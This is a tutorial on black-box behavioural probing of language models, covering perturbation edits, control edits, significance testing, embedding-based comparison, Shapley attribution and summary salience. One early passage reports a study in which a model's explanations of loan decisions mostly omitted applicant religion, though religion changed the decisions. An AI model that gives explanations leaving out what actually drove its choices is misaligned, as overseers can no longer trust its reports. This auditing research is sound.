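# Behavioural probing of black-box language models: inferring what a model prioritises and suppresses from changes to its input

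## What black-box probing measures

Behavioural probing is a way of studying a language model by experiment. A language model is a program that takes in a text (the prompt) and produces another (the response) one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The experimenter changes one thing in the prompt, collects many responses, and measures how they differ from the responses to a comparison prompt.

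The method requires only black-box access, which means the experimenter can send text to the model and read what comes back. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from grey-box and white-box access. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it computes for each token. White-box access gives access to the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activity as it runs. Black-box testers can sometimes also read the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer.

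Third parties often get only black-box access to a model, at the developer's discretion (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes some advantages of this access: an auditor can try inputs that have never come up in practice, repeat queries as needed, and reuse the same test after the developer changes the model's architecture. But the auditor cannot see the mechanism behind the model's outputs. Saying that a model "prioritises" emotional lines therefore means only that such lines appear in its summaries more often than comparable lines do, and "suppresses" likewise describes only behaviour.

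### Why not ask the model?

When asked what it left out of a summary and why, a model will usually give a fluent answer, but that answer is just another response to a prompt. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAMP* that it is still an open research question whether a model's stated reasoning mirrors the computation behind its decisions.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a model's explanations can omit a factor that affects its decisions. In the study, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 approved or rejected 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped between the two versions, only 12.4% of the responses gave religion as a reason. In one such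 pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. The effect is small and took thousands of applications to establish, but someone who read only the explanations would have had little reason to suspect it.

Models generate text with some randomness, so two responses to an identical prompt can differ. Because of this sampling noise, every quantity below is an average over many responses.

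### Four edits and a control

A perturbation is a controlled change to the input, and four kinds cover most experiments. The experimenter can insert a line, as with the sentence on religion, or delete one to test whether the response would be the same without it. The experimenter can also replace one item with another, such as a name or a figure, which keeps the text about the same length, or move a line, which changes only its position.

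Moving a passage belongs on the list of input changes because position alone can affect what a summary includes. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites work by Olabisi and Agrawal in which sorting tweets by dialect could bias a summary towards whichever group came first. The general effect may be small. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), average similarity between a summary and the beginning of its source ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 across models and datasets, compared with 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. On long legal documents, however, *ARC* (2025) found a strong U-shaped pattern, with summaries drawing more on the beginning and end of a document than on its middle. If an experimenter puts an emotional line at the top and a dull one in the middle, a difference in how the summary treats them could therefore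 come from either emotion or position.

No edit changes only the property under study. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender.

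Experimenters therefore need a control edit, which matches the tested edit in length, position and form but lacks the property of interest. The match in length matters. In a further test by Yang and colleagues, a small Llama model changed its answer to one medical question in 6% of cases when the paraphrase touched 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it touched 60%. Rerunning the unedited prompt can't replace the control. Of 14 results that stood out from sampling noise in those medical tests, 12 no longer stood out when compared with a paraphrase.

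The basic quantity is then a subtraction. Let $Y$ be the outcome measure, whatever the experimenter records from each response: 1 if a summary contains the line and 0 if it does not, or 1 if the model refuses the task and 0 if it complies. With a bar for the average over many responses,

$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{edit}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

For a yes-or-no outcome each average is a proportion, so the effect comes out in percentage points.

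### Retention and influence

Retention and influence are easy to confuse. Retention is how often a piece of the input reappears in the output. Influence is how much that piece changes the output, whether or not it reappears.

Suppose a maintenance report on a lift states on both page one and page three that the lift is out of service. Every summary includes this fact, so the line on page three has perfect retention, but deleting that line changes nothing because page one states the fact too. If the report also said that the reader will be the owner's insurance lawyer, the summaries might become more cautious and start listing dates without ever mentioning the lawyer. That line would have influence without retention. Much the same effect was measured in the loan applications, where the sentence on religion changed decisions but was mostly left out of the stated reasons.

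*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) makes a closely related distinction between corroborative attribution, which looks for the parts of a source that support a statement, and contributive attribution, which looks for the parts that caused it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for support may find nothing. Deleting the misread sentence should still change the response, so the experimenter can identify it as the cause.

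### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The experimenter makes four versions of the lift report by adding a different line to each, always in the same place and of about the same length. The experimenter then samples 40 three-sentence summaries of each version from the model.

| Extra line | Wording | Summaries containing it | Share | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
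| Emotional | "The caretaker wept as she told us how frightened the trapped tenants had been." | 32 of 40 | 80% | +45 |
| True but dull | "The cover of the motor housing has four hexagonal screws, all of the same size." | 12 of 40 | 30% | −5 |
| Insulting | "The caretaker is a lazy fool who could not find the motor room without a map." | 2 of 40 | 5% | −30 |
| Neutral control | "The caretaker met us at the front entrance and walked with us to the motor room." | 14 of 40 | 35% | n/a |

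The model omits the screws from 28 of the 40 summaries, but it omits the control, an unremarkable extra line, almost as often, so the omissions alone don't show that it neglects dull facts. The 5-point gap comes from two summaries, and sampling noise could easily produce it. The usual way to decide is a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would give so large a gap.

The +45 is far too large for that worry to apply, but the emotional line also reports that the tenants were trapped and frightened, and a careful human might keep it for that information. To attribute the effect to the emotion itself, the experimenter would need a control that says in neutral language that the tenants were trapped.

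### What an omission can mean

The insulting line is missing from 38 summaries, and the reason is hard to determine because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) observes, an omitted fact leaves no passage in the output to examine. At least three explanations fit the count. The model may have ranked the line below the material that filled the three sentences. Salience means this ranking, as shown by what a model keeps when space is short. The model may instead have failed to register the line at all. Or it may have suppressed the line, meaning that it registered the line, had room for it, and withheld it anyway.

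*OmitEHR* (2026), a method for checking hospital summaries, separately assesses how likely a clinician would be to include a sentence and whether the summary covers it. This is a sensible way to find the omissions that matter to a doctor, but a better count of omissions does not explain how they came about. To learn that, the experimenter has to change the input and check the output again.

The easiest follow-up is to ask directly about the line. Testers give the model the same report and ask, "Could the caretaker find the motor room?" A wrong answer, or a reply that the report contains nothing on the subject, suggests that the model did not register the line. A correct answer is limited evidence that the model registered it when summarising, because the question points to the line and the request for a summary did not. Moving the line to the top of the report can also help. If its count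 then rises much more than the control's, position was part of the problem. A refusal to answer is evidence of suppression. Charnock and colleagues note that where testers can read the chain of thought, it can help to tell a refusal from a real inability.

The experimenter can also allow a longer output, say twelve sentences instead of three. A line that was left out for lack of space should then appear in more summaries, and the control line shows how large an increase to expect. If the control line goes from 14 summaries to 36 while the insult goes from 2 to 3, lack of space no longer explains the gap.

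A control line of the same length states the same fact without the insult, for example by replacing "a lazy fool" with "a recent hire". Suppose the insulting line appears in 2 of 40 summaries. If the control appears in about 14, the insult accounts for the difference of about 12. If the control also appears in 2, the summaries were leaving out the fact about the map, and the insult made no difference.

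| Explanation | Direct question | Longer output | Inoffensive twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked low | Correct answer | Line comes back | Usually as rare as the insult |
| Not noticed | Wrong answer or none | Line still missing | As rare as the insult |
| Suppressed | Correct answer or refusal | Line still missing, or back in milder words | More common than the insult |

No single column is enough to show that a model suppresses a passage. That claim needs evidence that the model registered the content, that it had room to include it, and that it left the content out because it was offensive. A model might instead rank insults low because they carry little information about a lift, and the twin would then rank higher even though the model was withholding nothing. The longer output distinguishes that case from suppression.

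The "milder words" in the table complicate scoring. A summary might mention that the caretaker had trouble finding the motor room. This is softening, which keeps the content of a passage but makes its wording milder. A yes-or-no count can only record it as present or absent. The three-step scale in *OmitEHR* (absent, indirectly reflected, directly stated) suits it better.

Changing the source also helps with the simpler task of detecting omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* replaces a fact in the source with plausible alternatives and measures how much the probability of an already written summary shifts. The shift should be larger if the summary expresses the fact than if it omits it. The method scored 0.825 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.640 for the best method that only compared texts. It is a grey-box technique because it needs token probabilities, so a tester with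 black-box access has to sample new summaries and count instead.

### Where the method comes from

Economists ran experiments of this form on employers well before anyone ran them on language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, randomly assigned names to nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, so that only the name could cause a gap in callbacks. British researchers had tried something similar by 1970. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, discussed audits as a way to detect discrimination on internet platforms.

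The other source of these methods is machine learning. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes random words from a text, records how a classifier's output changes, and fits a weighted sum that gives each word a score. LIME showed that a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a calculation from game theory to score each feature by its average effect over combinations of the other features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete whole sentences from a prompt instead, and in one case 32 random deletions were enough to score a context of 98 sentences. Each of these methods explains a single output on a single input.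 To support a claim about how a model treats insults in general, researchers also need the economists' design, which repeats the same edit across many different texts.

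## Testing whether one changed line alters the response

Averaging over many responses reduces sampling noise but does not remove it, so the experimenter must test whether two groups of responses differ more than they would by chance. This test is simplest when every response is a yes or a no.

### A yes-or-no outcome

Suppose an experimenter gives a model the lift report and asks whether the owner should also close the building's other lift. One version of the report has a line identifying the reader as the owner's insurance lawyer, and the other has a neutral line of the same length instead. Suppose the model answers yes in 14 of 20 responses to the lawyer version and 6 of 20 to the neutral one.

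Fisher's exact test starts from the assumption that the line made no difference. The 40 responses contain 20 yeses, and on this assumption only chance decided where they fell, as if someone had shuffled all 40 responses and dealt them into two piles. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=14}^{20}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{20-k}}{\binom{40}{20}} \approx 0.026$$

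The factor of 2 counts the splits that are equally uneven in the other direction. This probability is the p-value. If the line had no effect, a gap this large would still turn up about once in 39 experiments. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, as it is here. The probability that the line has no effect is a different quantity, which also depends on how plausible an effect was beforehand.

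### Testing many lines

Suppose the experimenter tested 20 different lines and the best result was 14 against 6. If none of the lines has an effect and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The p-value of 0.026 is about ten times this threshold, so the result is not significant after the correction.

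More responses would settle it. If the same proportions held in 40 responses per version, 28 against 12, the p-value would fall to 0.0007. To plan ahead, the experimenter can use a standard approximation for the number of responses per version:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates of yes answers, $\alpha$ is the significance threshold, $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and each $z$ is a quantile of the standard normal distribution. For true rates of 70% and 30%, a threshold of 0.0025 and an 80% chance of detection, the formula gives 39. The usual adjustment for an exact test raises that to about 45.

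| True rates of yes | Responses per version, one line tested | Responses per version, 20 lines tested |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 26 | 45 |
| 60% and 40% | 105 | 190 |
| 55% and 45% | 410 | 760 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of responses needed, while testing 20 lines instead of one doesn't quite double it. Some automated searches for influential edits run each edit 30 times. With samples of that size, 21 responses against 9 gives a p-value of 0.004, which is still above the threshold for testing 20 lines.

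With a separate control for each of the 20 lines, 45 responses per version comes to 1,800 responses. Screening all the lines with 20 responses per version and then collecting fresh responses for the promising ones takes fewer. If only the lawyer line looks promising, the experimenter can test its fresh responses against 0.05. That test has to exclude the screening responses, because the experimenter used them to pick the line. For the same reason, the true gap is probably smaller than 40 points, so 26 new responses per version may be too few.

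### When the response is free text

A summary or a page of medical advice has no single yes-or-no answer to count. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) instead compares whole responses, using distribution-based perturbation analysis. This method measures how much a changed line influences the response, rather than whether the response retains the line's content.

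The experimenter begins by sampling $k$ responses to the original prompt and $k$ to the changed one. An embedding model then converts each response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Rauba and colleagues used OpenAI's ada-002 for most of their experiments. The similarity of two responses $y_i$ and $y_j$ with embeddings $e(y_i)$ and $e(y_j)$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

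$$s(y_i,y_j)=\frac{\langle e(y_i),e(y_j)\rangle}{\lVert e(y_i)\rVert\,\lVert e(y_j)\rVert}$$

The next step is to compute two sets of similarities. The null distribution, $P_0$, contains the similarity between every pair of responses to the original prompt, so it shows how much responses vary when the prompt is unchanged. The alternative distribution, $P_1$, contains the similarity between every response to the original prompt and every response to the changed one. With $k=20$ responses per prompt, $P_0$ has 190 values and $P_1$ has 400. If the edit had no effect, the two distributions should look alike.

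The effect size, written $\omega$, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

$$\omega=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P_0\Vert M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P_1\Vert M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P_0+P_1)$$

$D_{KL}(P\Vert M)$ is the sum of $P\log(P/M)$ over all values and measures how far $P$ departs from the mixture $M$. The divergence is zero when $P_0$ and $P_1$ are identical and grows as they become more different. It has no direction, so a large $\omega$ shows that the responses changed, but someone has to read them to find out how.

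Two finite collections of random responses never match exactly, so $\omega$ comes out above zero even for an edit with no effect. A permutation test shows how large it has to be. The experimenter pools the $2k$ responses, shuffles them, deals them into two groups of $k$, and recomputes $\omega$. After $B$ shuffles,

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with } \omega \text{ at least as large as observed}}{1+B}$$

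This uses the same reasoning as Fisher's test and needs no further queries to the model. However, 100 shuffles are too few for any result to pass the threshold for 20 lines, because the p-value cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.01.

The shuffling has to move whole responses, because each response contributes to many similarity scores. One odd response shifts dozens of scores at once, so shuffling the scores as if they were independent gives the wrong p-value. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) presents an earlier version of the method that did shuffle the scores. The 2025 paper corrects this, and p-values from the 2024 version are less trustworthy.

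### Roles, patients and other models

In the main case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, then repeated it with a role in front, such as "Act as a doctor". They expected the answers to change for non-medical roles but not for medical ones. The table gives $\omega$ for three of the models and includes the p-value where it was below 0.05.

| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B |
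|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41 (p < 0.01) |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 (p < 0.05) |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 (p < 0.05) |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26 (p < 0.05) | 0.18 |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28 (p < 0.01) | 0.28 (p < 0.05) | 0.19 |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33 (p < 0.01) | 0.14 |

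No medical role had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The doctor role's $\omega$ of 0.22 for GPT-4 is about what chance produces. The cut-off for significance depends on how much a model's responses vary anyway, so an $\omega$ of 0.24 was significant for Gemma while 0.27 was not for GPT-4.

The results gave less support to the expectation that non-medical roles would change the response. Only two of the four had a significant effect on GPT-4, and three of the four on GPT-3.5. A Bonferroni correction for the eight roles tested on each model would set the significance threshold at 0.00625, which GPT-3.5's results for the robot and the reviewer would not meet. Gemma's results were close to the reverse of the prediction. They fit Rauba and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models are less robust, but Phi-3-mini, also one of the smaller models, showed no significant change for any role.

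In another case study, Rauba and colleagues used edits whose correct effect they could specify in advance. Each prompt described a patient, such as a 70-year-old smoker with a given cholesterol level, and asked for advice on cardiovascular disease under the guidelines of NICE, Britain's clinical guidance body. Changing the patient's name should not alter the advice, but changing cholesterol or diabetes status enough to move the patient into another risk group should. They counted how often the test detected a change for each kind of edit. Phi-3-mini performed best when they allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B performed best at 5%.

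The method can also compare different models' responses to the same prompt. In the 2024 version, Rauba and colleagues compared other models' answers with GPT-4's and found a significant difference for Llama-3.1-8B ($\omega$ = 0.31, p = 0.02) but not for GPT-2 ($\omega$ = 0.28, p = 0.10). A non-significant result does not show that two sets of responses are the same, and GPT-2 is so much older and weaker than GPT-4 that their medical answers are unlikely to match. More likely, the sample was too small or the measure too coarse to establish the difference.

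Changes are harder to detect in long prompts, which matters when testing a one-line edit to a long document. When Rauba and colleagues varied the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens, the comedian role had an effect of 0.41 at 200 tokens (p < 0.001) and 0.17 at 900. No role had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens. The decline was uneven, with three medical roles but not the comedian having significant effects at 600 tokens.

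### Scoring every word

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), the same three researchers adapt the method to score each word of a prompt. They replace a word with a near-synonym, sample responses to the altered prompt, and measure how much the responses change. They used GPT-4 to generate the synonyms, such as "internal", "in-house" and "privileged" for "insider". Their sample code draws 40 responses per prompt.

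This version replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the energy distance, $E = 2A - B - C$. $A$ is the average distance between a response to the original prompt and a response to the edited one, $B$ is the average distance between two responses to the original prompt, and $C$ is the average distance between two responses to the edited prompt. $E$ is near zero when the edit makes no difference. A word's score is the average of $E$ over the synonyms that replace it, and darker shading marks words with higher scores.

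Their opening example shades the words in two requests for legal advice by their relative importance to the model's answer. In one, the advice depends most on the words for the alleged crime, as it should. In the other, the advice is sensitive to the person's name, which has no bearing on the legal question. Because the shading shows only relative importance, this is a reason to investigate but not yet evidence of bias. Names have no synonyms to substitute, so the next step would be to test many names across many cases, as in the résumé experiments.

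The p-values need similar care, because the method averages them over synonyms too. If three synonyms gave 0.001, 0.5 and 0.6 (invented numbers), the average would be 0.37, which would hide the strong effect of the first synonym. In the clinical example, a note about a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, although shading alone would have made them look important.

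Word rankings also barely agreed between models. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.14, and the closest pair of models scored 0.44. Rauba and colleagues take this as a real difference between models, but noisy rankings would also produce low scores. Comparing each model's ranking with its own ranking from a second run would help to distinguish these explanations.

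### When a fact appears twice

If a word occurs several times in a prompt, the word-by-word method changes one occurrence at a time and averages the scores. This fails whenever one occurrence makes another redundant. In the lift report, the two lines stating that the lift is out of service both score zero, even if that fact determines the whole response, because deleting either line leaves the other in place. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in groups of cooperating AI agents, where every score falls to zero when each agent has an identical clone, because removing any one agent changes nothing.

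The Shapley value, the calculation from game theory behind SHAP, avoids this. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ lines, and let $v(S)$ be the average outcome when the prompt contains only the lines in $S$. The value of line $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average change that line $i$ makes if the experimenter builds up the prompt one line at a time, over all possible orders. For the two copies, suppose the outcome is 1 if the prompt contains the fact at all and 0 if it doesn't. A copy that arrives first raises the outcome from 0 to 1, and a copy that arrives second adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so

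$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12\,[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})]=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves the general rule for a model's repeated attempts at a reasoning problem: $m$ identical items each receive $1/m$ of their joint value.

Lines can also matter only in combination. One line might state that the lift holds eight people and another that eleven were inside, so that a warning about overloading requires both. Deleting either line then removes the warning, and deletion gives each line a score of 1, as if there were two warnings to account for. The Shapley value is again one half each. That is a fair division, but it is identical to the result for the two copies, so the Shapley value alone cannot distinguish duplicates from lines that work only together. Four prompts can: one with both lines, one with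 each line alone, and one with neither. The interaction

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

is −1 for the duplicates and +1 for the lines that need each other. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for finding which passages in a long prompt led to a response, covers both situations, and includes a proof that a relevant passage gets a Shapley value above zero in either.

The main obstacle is the number of prompts required. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) reports that the exact calculation for $n$ documents takes $2^n-1$ summaries, each of which must also be evaluated. For 20 lines that is 1,048,575 prompts, or nearly 21 million responses at 20 per prompt, whereas deleting one line at a time takes 21 prompts. Sampling 200 random orders of the 20 lines, instead of using every order, reduces the total to at most about 4,000 prompts. The same paper also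 groups similar documents by their embeddings before the calculation. An experimenter can do something similar by hand, by finding all the copies of a fact and deleting them together.

A prompt with many lines missing may also be unnatural. "She told us how frightened the tenants had been" makes little sense without the line that introduces the caretaker, and a model may respond to the gap rather than to the loss of information. This problem is worse for Shapley values than for single deletions, because many of the prompts used to compute them lack half their lines. Replacing the missing lines with neutral ones keeps the text readable, but the neutral lines may also have some influence. Open-ended responses are a further difficulty because $v(S)$ has to be a single number, and Rauba and colleagues know of no well-founded theory of Shapley values for such text.

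An earlier method, context length probing, removes text only from the beginning. In *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, Cífka and Liutkus (2023) gave a model the last token before a chosen word, then the last two, and so on up to 1,023, and recorded how each extra token changed the prediction. In one passage, an owl swoops into a dining room and a character is later described as "mortally afraid of birds". Adding "owl" and "swoop" to the context brought the model's prediction for "birds" much closer to its full-context prediction. Cífka and Liutkus argue that text with its beginning missing is normal input, because developers usually cut training text into fixed-length chunks that can start anywhere, but this argument does not apply to text with gaps in the middle.

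Despite the paper's title, the method needs the probability of each token, which Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access. It also needs about one run per token in the document. Cífka and Liutkus tested it on two GPT-2 models and GPT-J, which are small by current standards. A token's score measures only what it adds to the text after it, so if a fact appears twice, the later copy gets all the credit. The Shapley value would average this result with the one from the reverse order, in which the earlier copy gets the credit.

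| Method | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one line at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Context length probing | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

### Where the embedding can mislead

Distribution-based perturbation analysis can detect only changes that show up in the embeddings. Rauba and colleagues assume that embeddings preserve meaning, so that if people judge two pairs of responses equally similar, the embeddings in each pair are equally far apart. Research on embeddings gives reasons to doubt this, especially when a short word reverses the meaning.

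Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, in one case with similarities of 0.94 and 0.82, and the ninth gave a tie. The problem was less extreme across a large collection of sentence pairs, where the embeddings put the negation closer for about 23% of pairs that people had rated nearly equivalent and 52% of pairs rated roughly similar. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), the similarity between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the embedding. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that 13 embedding models also handled numerical details poorly, averaging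 54% accuracy where guessing gives 50%.

The longer the text, the less a single change affects the similarity. In a long sentence about research grants from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be" to "may very well be" lowered the similarity to 0.96, while negating one version left it at 0.98.

The test compares the shift with the ordinary variation between responses, so it can still work when similarity is high. If responses to one prompt were nearly identical, at 0.99, a drop to 0.96 would stand out. But the test could easily miss a reversed diagnosis in the middle of a page of advice if similarity already ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 because of differences in wording.

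Whether a trivial change registers as significant also depends on the embedding and the distance measure. Rauba and colleagues found no significant effect for any of the four medical roles with ada-002, but when they repeated the analysis with three other embedding models, all 12 results were significant. Keeping ada-002 but replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with an energy distance also made all four roles significant. The largest effects held up better. The child role changed the answers more than the doctor role regardless of these choices. With an embedding called Jasper, for example, the child role scored 0.48 and the doctor role 0.07.

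Some of this sensitivity comes from the language model itself. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and then repeated the question with "R.A. Fisher". "Yes" answers rose from 87.0% to 94.8%, and with 168,700 responses to each version, the p-value was close to zero. One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not be the only difference. A gap of that size would usually be significant with a few hundred responses. With enough responses, almost any edit, however trivial, will produce a statistically significant difference.

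Acharyya and colleagues propose comparing the edit with a whole set of harmless rewordings instead of one original. If $\hat p'$ is the share of yeses after the edit and $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_m$ are the shares for the rewordings, the test statistic is

$$T=\min_j\,\lvert\hat p_j-\hat p'\rvert$$

and the edit counts as having an effect only if $T$ exceeds a chosen margin. Suppose three rewordings give 83%, 87% and 95%. An edit that gives 92% is within 3 points of the nearest, so it has done no more than a rewording might. An edit that gives 60% is 23 points away. Adding rewordings makes the test stricter, since each one is another chance for a noisy estimate to land near the edit's. The published version handles only yes-or-no responses.

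For free text, an experimenter can check the embedding before relying on it by reversing the crucial statement by hand in each of 20 saved responses, then separately making harmless paraphrases. The test should detect a change in the first case but not the second. When the crucial fact is known in advance, counting how many responses state it and using Fisher's test is simpler and needs no embedding.

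## Which facts survive as a summary gets shorter

An experimenter can also leave the document alone and vary only the length limit. A model can keep most of a clinical-trial abstract in 200 words but must leave most of it out in 10. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) measured salience by asking models for summaries of up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and tracking which facts remained at each length.

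The study covered 13 models: Mistral, Mixtral, two versions of OLMo, seven Llama models from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. None is newer than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each model wrote five summaries per document at each length. Most of the documents were of kinds that people seldom summarise, so the models had few published examples to imitate.

| Documents | Number | Average length (words) | Questions |
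|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 200 | 290 | 21 |
| Related-work sections of computational linguistics papers | 185 | 459 | 14 |
| Discussion sections of astrophysics papers | 106 | 703 | 13 |
| Meeting transcripts | 90 | 10,837 | 10 |

The model writes each summary from the full document rather than from a longer summary, so losses do not build up as they do in repeated retelling.

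### One question through the pipeline

The researchers measured how well each summary answered a set of questions. GPT-4o read sample summaries and generated questions that most documents of that kind would answer. Software grouped questions that paraphrased each other, and the researchers merged overlapping groups by hand. Llama 3.1 8B then answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, checked whether each summary supported each claim.

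One of the clinical questions is "How were the participants or subjects of the study selected and divided?" For a trial of the diabetes drug DBPR108, the answer describes a multicentre, double-blind phase 3 study that randomly assigned 766 adults with type 2 diabetes to DBPR108 (462 patients), sitagliptin (152) or placebo (152).

Suppose this answer splits into eight claims: the study had several centres, it was double-blind, it was phase 3, the participants were adults with type 2 diabetes, assignment was random, the groups received DBPR108, sitagliptin or placebo, there were 766 participants, and the groups had 462, 152 and 152 members. If $A_t$ is the set of claims that answer question $t$, and $e(a,s)$ is 1 when summary $s$ supports claim $a$ and 0 when it does not, the answerability score is

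$$f(t,s)=\frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a\in A_t}e(a,s)$$

The trial is real, but the split into claims and the summaries below are invented.

| Limit | Summary | Claims supported | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | "Trial tests DBPR108 in adults with type 2 diabetes." | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| 20 words | "A randomised phase 3 trial compared DBPR108 with sitagliptin and placebo in adults with type 2 diabetes." | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
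| 50 words | The same, with the several centres, the double-blinding, the 766 participants and a sentence on the results | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |

Trienes and colleagues average these scores over all the documents that answer each question. They call the result a content salience map, which has a row for each question and a column for each summary length.

### What the models kept

In the clinical-trial summaries, the study's focus and the condition being treated already scored high at 10 words. Study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. The summaries consistently represented adverse effects when the abstract covered them, although only 26% of abstracts did.

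Repeated runs of the same model included largely the same claims. Trienes and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other documents, and it fell slightly as summaries got longer.

They also report that each question's average score hardly changed between runs, with a correlation of 0.98. This is weaker evidence of consistent priorities, because a baseline that picked text at random reached 0.92. An average over about a hundred documents is stable even if the choices within each document are arbitrary.

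### Does the first fact dropped matter least?

The maps measure salience only if models drop the least important facts first. Trienes and colleagues checked two conditions for this, one of which is that summaries come close to the requested length. All the models tended to write too little, though the newer ones came closer. OLMo could not follow the limits at all.

The other condition is that a longer summary keeps everything in the shorter ones. Incremental consistency measures this as

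$$IC=\frac{\text{claims that, once included, stay in at every greater length}}{\text{claims included at any length}}$$

The three DBPR108 summaries contain seven claims between them. If the 50-word version had left out that the trial was phase 3, six of the seven would be consistent, giving a score of 0.86. All the models scored well above the random baseline, and stronger models scored higher. Sampling with more randomness lowered the scores by 1% to 9%. Trienes and colleagues conclude that the method may be less reliable for OLMo, Mistral and Llama 2, which make up six of the 13 models.

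These checks show that the better models drop facts in a fairly stable order, but that order does not necessarily reflect importance. A model may also drop a fact early because it takes many words to state. "Type 2 diabetes" takes three words, while the average answer about a clinical trial took 31 words and contained 6.5 claims. The average answer about a meeting took 162 words, which no 10-word summary could hold. The score therefore penalises questions with long answers, which may partly explain why statistical results appear so late. Comparing only questions with equally long answers would remove the problem.

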